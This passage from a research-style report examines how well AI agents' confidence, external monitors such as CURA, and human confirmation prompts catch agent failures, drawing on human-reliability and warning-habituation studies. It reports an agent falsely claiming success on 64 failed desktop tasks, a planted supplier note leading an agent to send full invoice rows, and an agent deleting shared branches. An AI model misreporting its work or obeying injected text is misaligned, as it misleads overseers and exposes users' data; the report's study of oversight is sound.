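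RUPA has the highest average for every model, 0.01 to 0.05 above the next best method, but it does not lead on every benchmark. On τ²-bench, UProp did better than RUPA for Gemma4-31B and much better for GPT-oss-120B (0.716 against 0.577). Ma and colleagues wrote their own versions of SAUP and UProp because no official code was available. They also used three samples per task for methods that rely on repeated sampling. UProp normally uses ten, so it might do better with its usual settings.

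The choice of model affects AUROC more than the choice of method. RUPA's AUROC differs by 0.28 between the best and worst models, but for any one model it differs from that of plain token entropy by less than 0.10. A method that works well with one model may therefore be useless with another.

Shi and colleagues compared LProp with SAUP, Tracer, UProp and the method of Zhang and colleagues on four question sets and two models. LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight settings. On yes/no questions with Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.80 and the next best method scored 0.70. However, each method was tested on its own final answers, which differed between methods, and LProp learned from labelled questions while UProp did not. SAUP scored higher than UProp in four settings and lower in the other four. On StrategyQA, SAUP with its plain distances scored 0.51 for both models, whereas the same version scored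 between 0.76 and 0.81 in its original tests, which used other models and a different set-up. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues compared LProp with RUPA.

### Whether agents know when they are failing

If an agent could detect that a run was going wrong, it could report this, and many of these calculations would be unnecessary. Lin and colleagues propose measuring this ability with the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, which compares confidence with outcomes at several points along a run, not only at the final answer. These checkpoints are points of measurement and require no action from the user. Calibration at each separate step would not be enough, because it does not carry over to the whole run.

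Calibration must be measured separately at each point in a run because combining the points can hide overconfidence. Suppose an agent always reports 80% confidence. At step 5, it has 300 runs in progress, of which 255 will succeed. At step 40, 100 of these are still going, and 65 will succeed. Across both steps, 320 of the 400 measurements (80%) come from runs that succeed, so the agent appears perfectly calibrated. But at step 40 it is overconfident by 15 percentage points, when the user might be deciding whether to let it continue.

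Lin and colleagues found this pattern in real runs. Overconfidence appeared only late in the runs and disappeared when they pooled the measurements. They tested four models in three experiments, with runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The baseline probably does well because runs in trouble tend to last longer, and an agent near its step limit has little time to recover. An agent that understood its situation should be able to beat the baseline, since it has access to the step number and everything that has happened in the run.

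The agent's final report can be just as uninformative. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) ran an agent based on Qwen3.7-plus on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. The agent fully solved 290. Of the 71 it failed, it claimed success on 64, ran out of steps on six, and was stopped by a content filter on one. It could have declared failure but never did, and 61 of the 64 false claims mentioned no obstacle.

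The agent claimed success in 331 runs and was right in 267 of them (80.7%). Its success rate over all runs was 80.3%, so its claims gave the user almost no information about whether a task was done. Claims of success by a smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, were somewhat more informative. That model succeeded in 32.1% of all runs and in 44.9% of those where it claimed success.

The agent's reasoning contained signs of trouble. In one failed run it wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then reported that it had finished. Phrases that suggest difficulty or a change of approach appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs and 131 of the 290 successful ones. They averaged 25.6 per failed run and 3.5 per successful run, although failed runs were also 2.4 times as long. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate deception.

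The same model was much better at recognising impossible tasks before it started. In a separate stage where it could inspect the computer but not change anything, it refused 20 of 27 infeasible tasks and no feasible ones. It therefore had some ability to judge whether a task could be done, yet it never admitted failure afterwards.

### An external monitor

CURA is a monitor that watches the agent from outside and doesn't ask it anything. It uses six signals: phrases about changing approach, unusual step times and lengths, unexpected changes on the screen, the number of tokens written, the variety of screens visited and how new each screen is. It puts these on a common scale and adds them up to give a score Sₜ for step t. The monitor then keeps a running total:

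Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

Suspicious steps raise the total, and ordinary steps lower it, though never below zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold, so a long unproductive stretch will trigger it, but a single odd step usually won't. At one setting the threshold was 16.97, and a run that scored 2.5 at every step would set off the alarm at the ninth step.

Kumar and colleagues chose the threshold using successful runs that they hadn't used to build the signals. For a limit of 10%, the procedure guarantees with 95% confidence that no more than 10% of successful runs will set off the alarm. They checked this on 200 random splits of the data, and the false alarm rate exceeded the limit in 4.5% of them. The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the alarm detects, and it holds only while successful runs resemble those used to set the threshold. When the researchers gave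 the agent a stronger planning model, the false alarm rate tripled.

At the 10% setting, the alarm went off in 42.3% of failed runs, a median of 31 steps before the end, and in 6.6% of successful runs. That amounts to about 30 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so about 60% of alarms were correct. The absence of an alarm was less informative, since around 13% of runs without one also failed.

Much simpler alarms, based only on the number of tokens or steps, did nearly as well as CURA. In a test on runs not used for calibration, CURA caught 41% of failures at the 10% setting, while the token and step alarms each caught 34%. At the stricter 5% setting, the token alarm did slightly better than CURA, and at 20%, CURA caught 56% and the step alarm 47%. On finished runs, the monitor's AUROC of 0.828 was not significantly better than the 0.802 of a plain token count.

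CURA is best at detecting failures when the agent struggles. It caught 61% of failures in tasks that involved several applications, but only 22% in browser tasks and none in document or media-player tasks, where failed runs tended to be short and smooth. In one document task, the agent correctly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about the required style. With the right content, the same agent needed 32 steps to succeed, and nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs. Ines's booking would look equally normal, because the agent booked the wrong room without difficulty.

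### Using the scores

A score with an AUROC above 0.5 can help a team choose which runs to review when it doesn't have time to review them all. Kumar and colleagues found that the fifth of runs with the highest risk scores contained 52% of all failures, whereas a random fifth would contain about 20% on average. When they set those high-risk runs aside, the success rate among the remaining runs was 88%, up from 80% across all runs.

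A score can also trigger a check during the run. In another experiment, when an alarm went off, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, inspected the agent's recent steps and corrected it. The alarm went off in 38 of the 70 tasks that the agent had previously failed, and the agent now completed 23. It also went off in 46 tasks that the agent had previously completed, and the agent now failed 8 of them. The share of tasks solved rose from 80.3% to 84.5%. Some outcomes will have changed simply because the agent tried the tasks again, and Kumar and colleagues did not test random interventions.

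Ranking runs only requires that failed runs tend to score higher. To treat a score as a probability of failure, a team has to calibrate it on runs whose outcomes it knows. One way is to fit a curve of the form 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · s + b))), where s is the score and the data determine a and b. Shi and colleagues fitted such curves for a related risk estimator, using 103 to 123 questions per setting. The calibration runs should come from the agent's own deployment, with the same model, tools and kind of task, because both AUROC and false alarm rates changed considerably between settings. The team separately decides how high the probability must be before the agent interrupts the user, based on how disruptive a question would be and how much harm an error would do.

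The outcome labels also have to come from a source other than the agent. If a team had accepted every claim of success in the OSWorld experiment, 64 of the 331 runs labeled successful would have been failures, and the monitor would have been trained to classify them as normal. For hotel bookings, a later check of expense claims against the current travel policy would provide better labels than the agent's message that the room is booked.

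## What a confirmation step does to the error rate

A user at a confirmation step can approve a wrong result or reject a correct one, so the step has its own error rates. The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong results that the user rejects. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of correct results that the user rejects.

Let R be the probability that an item is correct before the check. The user approves correct items with probability 1 − f and wrong ones with probability 1 − d. As shares of all items, (1 − f)R are correct and approved, and (1 − d)(1 − R) are wrong and approved. The probability that an approved item is correct is therefore

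P(correct | approved) = (1 − f)R / ((1 − f)R + (1 − d)(1 − R))

Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 bookings, 800 of them correct, and users reject 3% of the correct ones. The table compares three catch rates. All of these inputs are illustrative.

| Catch rate | Correct bookings approved | Wrong bookings approved | Share of approved bookings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 776 | 172 | 0.82 |
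| 0.50 | 776 | 100 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 776 | 20 | 0.97 |

With a catch rate of 0.14, users stop 28 wrong bookings and 24 correct ones, which doesn't seem to justify a thousand interruptions. More generally, a check multiplies the odds that an item is correct by (1 − f) / (1 − d), where f is the share of correct items that users reject and d is the share of wrong items they reject. Approved items are therefore more reliable than before only if d is greater than f.

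The formula covers only approved items, and Ines still needs a hotel room after she rejects a booking. With a catch rate of 0.50, users reject 124 bookings, and 776 of the 1,000 requests end in a correct booking, compared with 800 without the check. The check prevents 100 wrong bookings, but the number of correct bookings rises only if the agent tries again. If it makes one more attempt at each rejected booking, without a second check, and gets 80% of them right, 875 requests succeed. If it gets only 40% right, perhaps because it corrects the dates but keeps the old price limit, 826 succeed.

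### What an approval rate can't show

A company can easily count how often users approve an agent's proposals, but this approval rate, (1 − f)R + (1 − d)(1 − R), depends on three unknown quantities. Suppose users approve 97% of bookings. They may be perfect reviewers of an agent that gets 3% wrong, in which case every approved booking is correct. Or they may be rejecting 3% at random, in which case, if the agent gets 20% of its bookings wrong, 20% of the approved ones are wrong too.

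Changes in the approval rate are just as ambiguous. A rise from 90% to 97% could mean that the agent has improved or that users have stopped reading what they approve.

To measure how often users catch errors and how often they reject correct bookings, the company has to check both approved and rejected bookings against a source other than the users' decisions. Suppose users approve 970 of 1,000 bookings, and a later audit finds errors in 10 of those and in 20 of the 30 rejected ones. Users caught 20 of the 30 errors, a catch rate of 67%, and rejected 10 of the 970 correct bookings, a false rejection rate of about 1%. Auditing only the rejected bookings would show that most rejections were justified, but not how many errors users had missed.

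Estimating the share of errors that users catch takes more data when the agent makes fewer errors. If 1,000 bookings contain only 10 errors and users catch 5, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 19% to 81%.

### When the agent's error also affects the check

The catch rate also depends on what the user can see. This is often the agent's own summary, as in Ines's prompt before payment, so an early error can corrupt both the action and the evidence for it. A user who would catch most errors by checking the original sources may catch far fewer by reading the summary.

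Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants face a similar problem when one worker checks another. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) sets out a method for this, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). It also describes a check that failed in an assembly plant. An inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque (turning force) for a part in his own procedures, then watch the assembler apply it. Instead, he asked the assembler what the value should be. The assembler then applied the wrench while looking at the inspector rather than the meter, and stopped when the inspector said it was fine.

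Swain and Guttmann estimate that this inspection, done properly, would catch 90% of wrong settings. The way the two men did it, it was no better than one person working unchecked. An analyst who assumed the 90% catch rate would therefore underestimate the failure rate by a factor of ten. If the agent tells Ines both the price of the room and the limit to compare it with, she is in much the same position as the inspector.

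THERP estimates how likely a second task is to fail when the first has failed. It starts from k, the probability that the second task would fail if the two were independent, and raises it according to one of five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are cases of a single formula:

P(second fails | first failed) = a + (1 − a)k

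Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete.

In a confirmation step, the agent's wrong booking is the first failure and the user's approval of it is the second. If the user would miss 10% of wrong bookings when working from independent evidence, then k = 0.10, and with high dependence the user misses (1 + 0.10) / 2, or 55%, of them. The last column of the table is again calculated with assumed values of R = 0.80 and f = 0.03.

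| Dependence | Formula | Wrong bookings missed | Share of approved bookings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 0.975 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 14.5% | 0.964 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 22.9% | 0.944 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 55% | 0.876 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 0.795 |

If the user's errors depend completely on the agent's, the user approves every wrong booking and still rejects a few correct ones, so the approved bookings are slightly less reliable than they would be with no check.

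An analyst has to judge which level of dependence applies. Swain and Guttmann illustrate this with a tax return. If someone checks a column of figures by adding it again in the same direction, the two attempts are highly dependent. Adding from the bottom instead makes the dependence low, though they could still misread a 3 that looks like an 8 both times. If they wait a day and start afresh, the arithmetic is essentially independent, but they will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way. A firm that prepares the return from the customer's own record of expenses depends completely on that record and can't catch a believable false entry. By the same reasoning, Ines would probably gain more from opening the booking page once than from reading the agent's summary twice.

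Little evidence supports the fractions. Swain and Guttmann chose values that gave believable answers, and Yang and Park point out that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades, although the handbook recommended revising them as data came in. Yang and Park began that work with students operating a simulated reactor, and estimated degrees of dependence between 20% and 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials in which both actions failed only once or twice, and the actions were successive tasks by one person, not one person's check of another. The hotel calculation therefore shows how much dependence could matter, but can't predict what a particular user will miss.

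Two confirmation steps in the same run are rarely independent. If a user alone would catch half of all errors at plan approval and half at the payment prompt, 25% would get through both steps if they were independent. With high dependence, the user misses 75% of the remaining errors at the second step, and 37.5% get through. Singh and Pawar's second and third automatic gates likewise caught few false figures that the first had missed.

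Swain and Guttmann report a similar pattern among people. In an experiment at an electronics plant, inspectors found 45% of defects in the first inspection, about 15% more in each of the next two, and essentially nothing new after the sixth. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge. For routine work in a power plant, Swain and Guttmann assume high dependence between successive checkers and no added benefit from having more than two.

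### Errors that seldom occur

Even with independent evidence, people may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

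Wolfe describes two later tests in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. In the first, volunteers searched images of baggage for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000 bags. In the second, Wolfe and colleagues slipped 100 cases, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of a Boston breast screening service over nine months, so that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a laboratory session where half the patients had cancer.

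How often each kind of target appears also affects whether people spot it. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that in a game where players screen luggage for 78 illegal items, detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If approving an agent's work is similar, the frequency of each kind of error matters as well as the agent's overall reliability. An agent might get one booking in twenty wrong but drop a refund condition only once in a thousand, so Ines could be alert to wrong dates and still not notice that the condition is missing.

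When targets are rare, people usually raise fewer false alarms as well. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarises the usual explanation: people demand more evidence before reporting a target and give up the search sooner when they don't find one. In the detector model, both d and f fall. A company would then see more approvals and fewer needless rejections, which look like progress, while its users missed a larger share of the errors.

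Researchers have found this hard to prevent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right, but this also produced more false alarms. Inserting known targets throughout the work, again with feedback, can help too, but the benefit seems to extend poorly to other kinds of target.

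This complicates the measurement of catch rates. A company with too few real errors to measure could plant some in its confirmation prompts and count how many of them users reject. But if it plants enough to make errors noticeably more common, users may become more alert, and the measured rate will then be higher than the rate in ordinary work. The team in Boston avoided this by adding its cases slowly, which is also why the study took so long.

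The tendency to miss rare targets has limits. Some misses are hasty responses, and people catch many of them if they can correct their last answer. Rarity can also have the opposite effect when people judge categories. They start to count borderline cases as examples of a category when clear examples become scarce, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. Cox examines whether feedback helps to explain why the two effects differ. Deciding whether a €178 room is "reasonable" may be more like judging a category than searching a suitcase for a knife. Most of the evidence for missed targets comes from images, whereas a booking prompt is a few lines of text.

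### Automation that usually works

People may also check less carefully because they have come to rely on a system. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the evidence. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. The system missed some faults, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. Those with constant reliability caught far fewer of the faults it missed.

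When watching for engine faults was the volunteers' only task, they detected failures well whether or not the reliability was constant. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention. They find it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Many users of agents have competing tasks, since a large part of an agent's appeal is that they can do something else while it works.

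The experiment compared constant with changing reliability, so by itself it doesn't show that people monitor more reliable systems less closely. Parasuraman and Manzey also cite experiments that do suggest this. They discuss the objection that someone who seldom checks a reliable system may be dividing their attention sensibly, and that a missed failure doesn't prove they were careless. The error rate is the same either way. If Ines sensibly glances at the prompt for two seconds because the last fifty bookings were fine, d is still low for the fifty-first.

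Swain and Guttmann describe the same tendency between human colleagues. A checker who believes that an operator is reliable expects the work to be correct and often misses even obvious errors. With a novice, the checker may take extra care. They estimate that a checker misses 10% of errors in routine checks with a written procedure and 5% in special one-off checks, such as a supervisor watching a novice. They had no measurements of checkers in nuclear plants, and based these figures on their experience in weapons production and on studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. The low end of that range came partly from work in which at most 1% of items were defective.

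### The catch rate as agents improve

These findings suggest that d may fall as R rises, because a better agent makes errors rarer and gives users more reason to trust it. This is an inference, since none of the experiments involved people approving an AI agent's actions, and the size of any fall is unknown. User studies of permission prompts, plans and finished work measure the catch rate more directly, but a single measurement can't show how it changes as agents improve.

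Improvements to the agent may also lower the catch rate by removing the obvious errors first, even if users stay just as attentive. This is also an inference. Suppose that 100 of 200 wrong bookings have obvious errors, of which users catch 90%, and the other 100 have subtle errors, of which they catch 10%. The overall catch rate is 50%. If a new version of the agent eliminates 80 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, the same users, reading just as carefully, catch 28 of the remaining 120, or 23%.

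A lower catch rate doesn't necessarily make approved work less reliable if the agent also makes fewer errors. In the illustrative case where R = 0.80 and users catch half of the agent's errors, 11.4% of approved bookings are wrong. If the agent improves to R = 0.95, this share falls to about 5% even if users stop catching errors.

The result is different if users start out as good reviewers. With R = 0.80 and a catch rate of 90%, 2.5% of approved bookings are wrong. If the agent improves to R = 0.95 but the catch rate falls to 50%, with f still at 0.03, the agent makes a quarter as many errors, yet 2.6% of approved bookings are wrong. A company that still used the catch rate it measured on the old agent would expect only 0.5%.

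## What users catch when asked to permit single actions

In a coding study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) blocked a clearly dangerous command at a permission prompt. Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor, and they worked in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, the command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command could do no harm because the study changed only the text on the screen.

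With this many testers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of dangerous commands they blocked is narrow, from about 12% to 16%. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic concludes that people did worse as sessions got longer. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compared different people. Someone who approves every prompt immediately reaches the fiftieth sooner than someone who reads them, so the group that saw the command late may have contained more people who were careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group.

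It also does not report how often testers blocked safe commands. If they blocked 3% of them, a person's approval would multiply the odds that a command was safe by only 0.97 / 0.864, or 1.12. After 50 prompts the factor would be 1.02, so an approval would provide almost no information about whether the command was safe.

Anthropic ran the study while deciding whether to replace most prompts with review by a second model, so it had a reason to look for weaknesses in human review. The second model did far better on the same commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

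Anthropic's testers were also not working on their own projects, and had little to lose if a command deleted something. Experiments on browser warnings suggest that this matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a laboratory study in which 46% of participants said they clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the lab or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of all participants ignored a warning on a banking site, compared with 36% of those using their own passwords. People guarding their own files might therefore do better than the testers did. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

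The study also tested only clearly dangerous commands, but many of an agent's mistakes look ordinary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes an agent asked to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Whether the command is a mistake depends on what the user meant, which can't be determined from its text. Users probably miss more errors of this kind, although a user like Ines might spot a wrong arrival date because she knows her own plans.

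### Why users reject plans more often than prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. The rise could mean that the agent has improved or that users have become less careful.

The mix of prompts may have changed too. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. These rules mostly remove prompts for routine commands, so the commands that still require approval should be riskier on average, and users should reject more of them. Other changes must have outweighed this effect.

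Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than permission prompts. That may be right, but several other explanations are possible.

One reason users might reject plans more often than single commands is that a plan contains many decisions. If a plan combined 16 independent choices and users objected to each 3% of the time, they would reject 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even if they examined each choice no more closely than a command.

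A user may also reject a plan that contains no error, because they prefer another approach or have thought of a new requirement. Most individual commands, by contrast, are harmless and give the user no reason to object. People who switch to plan mode have also asked for something to review, often because they expect to want changes.

Plans are easier to understand as well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. It gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script. A user could read the prompt carefully and still have no basis for rejecting it.

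Testers in the study did not block most of the dangerous commands, so users' low rejection rate on prompts can't be only because nearly all commands were safe. There is no comparable figure for plans, because the 39% includes rejections of good plans. A fair comparison would require planting known errors that are similarly hard to catch in both prompts and plans.

### Sessions with the prompts switched off

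Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Most of the rules users write are also very broad. About 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing any shell command.

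New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which draws on an earlier Anthropic study. Anthropic describes this increase as accumulating trust. Some of it may also occur because people who dislike supervising an agent closely are more likely to keep using it for hundreds of sessions.

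A catch rate measured at prompts therefore overstates how well prompts protect users. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, and users caught 13.6% of them wherever prompts were on, they would catch only about 10% of all dangerous commands. In the incident reports, automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 cases, more than twice as many as uninformative prompts did. The users accepted the risk of automatic approval because otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

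### Experiments in which wrong actions were common

Two smaller experiments found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day in which an agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

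Participants' decisions varied widely between actions. About 79% refused to let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% stopped it from calling the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted the call as an error because nobody had asked for it, though some participants may have found it helpful.

A second group of 35 people first wrote standing rules for four categories, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still reached them as prompts. They then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who saw the same prompt wording but had written no rules. This doesn't prove that writing rules made people more lenient, because the second group saw only the actions that their own rules left for them to decide.

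*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how the information in a prompt affects the catch rate. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Text planted in a supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so a prompt that describes only this action gives the user no reason to object.

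Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests caught | Legitimate requests rejected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, with the exact arguments | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
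| The same facts, linked to a statement of the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval that includes zero. More information also took longer to review. At 100 prompts a day, reviewing the short descriptions would take about 27 minutes and reviewing the logs over an hour.

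Errors were common in both experiments, making up 39% of actions in Yan's and half of requests in Hossain and colleagues'. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session. People tend to miss a larger share of targets in visual searches when the targets are rare, and the same may be true of permission prompts. Judging requests was also the main task for the experiments' participants, whereas Anthropic's testers had coding work to do.

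Repetition within the session can explain only part of the gap, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Either they missed most of these for some reason other than the number of prompts, or they had already learned to click through prompts before the study began.

### How reviewers of agents' code change over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looks for habituation, a declining response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence, in people who review pull requests on GitHub. It follows the same reviewers over several months of ordinary work. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and a reviewer can approve it, comment on it or ask for changes. Each pull request covers a piece of finished work, so the decision is larger than in a typical permission prompt.

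Yu and colleagues analyzed 11,429 reviews of agents' code, written over seven months in 2025 by 400 people who each wrote at least ten. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenth, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving and 28% became less so.

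Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time from opening a pull request to its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues.

If the agents had improved, approvals should have risen even among reviewers who stayed just as careful. Yu and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence against this explanation:

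- **Experience and date.** In separate regressions for 343 reviewers, approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date. But the two increase together for any one reviewer, and the median reviewer wrote only 17 reviews, so the regressions can't separate them well.
- **Size of the changes.** The median pull request did not get smaller, so reviewers weren't simply seeing shorter changes. Changes of the same size could still have become better.
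- **Human code.** In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient about everything. But this is also what one would expect if agents had improved and people had not.
- **Different agents.** Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by 9 to 10 percentage points for each of Codex, Copilot and Devin. One agent's improvement couldn't explain that, although all three received updates during the period.

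The best evidence that reviewers were reading less closely is that they left fewer comments, a decline concentrated among those who had become more approving. But people usually comment when they want something changed, so a reviewer who read every line would also comment less if the code kept improving.

Selection could also contribute to the rise. The study compared each reviewer with themselves, so a change in the mix of reviewers can't have produced it. But of the 2,494 reviewers in the data set, the study kept only those who had done ten or more reviews. That excludes anyone who became fed up with agents' code and stopped before their tenth, which would favour people whose opinion was improving. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks agents do well and given them more of those.

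Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality. Habituation is a plausible explanation for their results, but so is a mixture of better code and well-founded trust. An independent count of the defects in code approved early and late would help decide between these explanations.

### What practitioners say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

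| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely | 76.6% |
| They check unexpected requests more closely | 63.6% |

The 47.7% of survey respondents who said they read requests carefully is hard to reconcile with the tester study unless careful reading often fails to reveal danger or people overestimate how carefully they read. If the two groups were alike and only careful readers blocked the dangerous command, those readers would still have caught only about 29% of the commands. This comparison is rough because the groups differed and the survey respondents were volunteers, many of them recruited through professional contacts and social media. Even within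 the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, many more than said they read the requests carefully.

More than three quarters of respondents said they were more careful with risky actions. If they can do this reliably, a low catch rate on ordinary commands would matter less. But a person has to read a prompt at least briefly to notice the risk, and Anthropic's testers approved most commands chosen to be clearly dangerous.

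The interviews suggest why people stop reading the requests. One participant said that careful review cancels out the time an agent saves, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Others blamed deadlines. Salerno and colleagues warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since a tired user who clicks "allow" fifty times may not have decided to always allow that action.

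### Habituation to security warnings

Researchers studied similar behaviour long before AI agents existed. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt used Chrome and Firefox data to study how people responded to 25.4 million browser security warnings. The warnings concerned sites that spread harmful software (malware), sites that trick people into revealing passwords (phishing), and sites whose identity the browser couldn't verify because of a problem with their security certificate. The table shows how often users continued past each type of warning.

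| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People can respond well to security warnings. When shown a malware warning, 93% of Firefox users and 77% of Chrome users turned back. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, so the share of users who turned back is close to a catch rate.

Certificate warnings were different because many were false alarms caused by badly configured sites. Chrome also showed the same warning on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to continue. Akhawe and Felt suspect that this repetition made Chrome users pay less attention. It also inflates Chrome's figure directly, because a person who often returns to one harmless site is counted each time.

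The most common certificate problem accounted for 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and users continued past 81.8% of them. They continued past only 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates, which made up 17.6% of the total. Users also decided faster when the problem was common, clicking through about half of those warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as fatigue, but some users may have learned correctly that the common warning rarely meant danger.

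Requiring more clicks didn't seem to help. Of the Firefox users who had made the first two clicks needed to get past a certificate warning, 84% also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then carry out the decision. If that is also true of agents, adding an "Are you sure?" step to a permission prompt would achieve little.

Phone permissions are closer to agent prompts, because they ask the user to grant access without saying anything is wrong. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions when the user installed it. Only 17% of the laboratory participants looked at the list, and 42% didn't know permissions existed, according to slides by Egelman (2012), one of the researchers. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions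 about what permissions meant.

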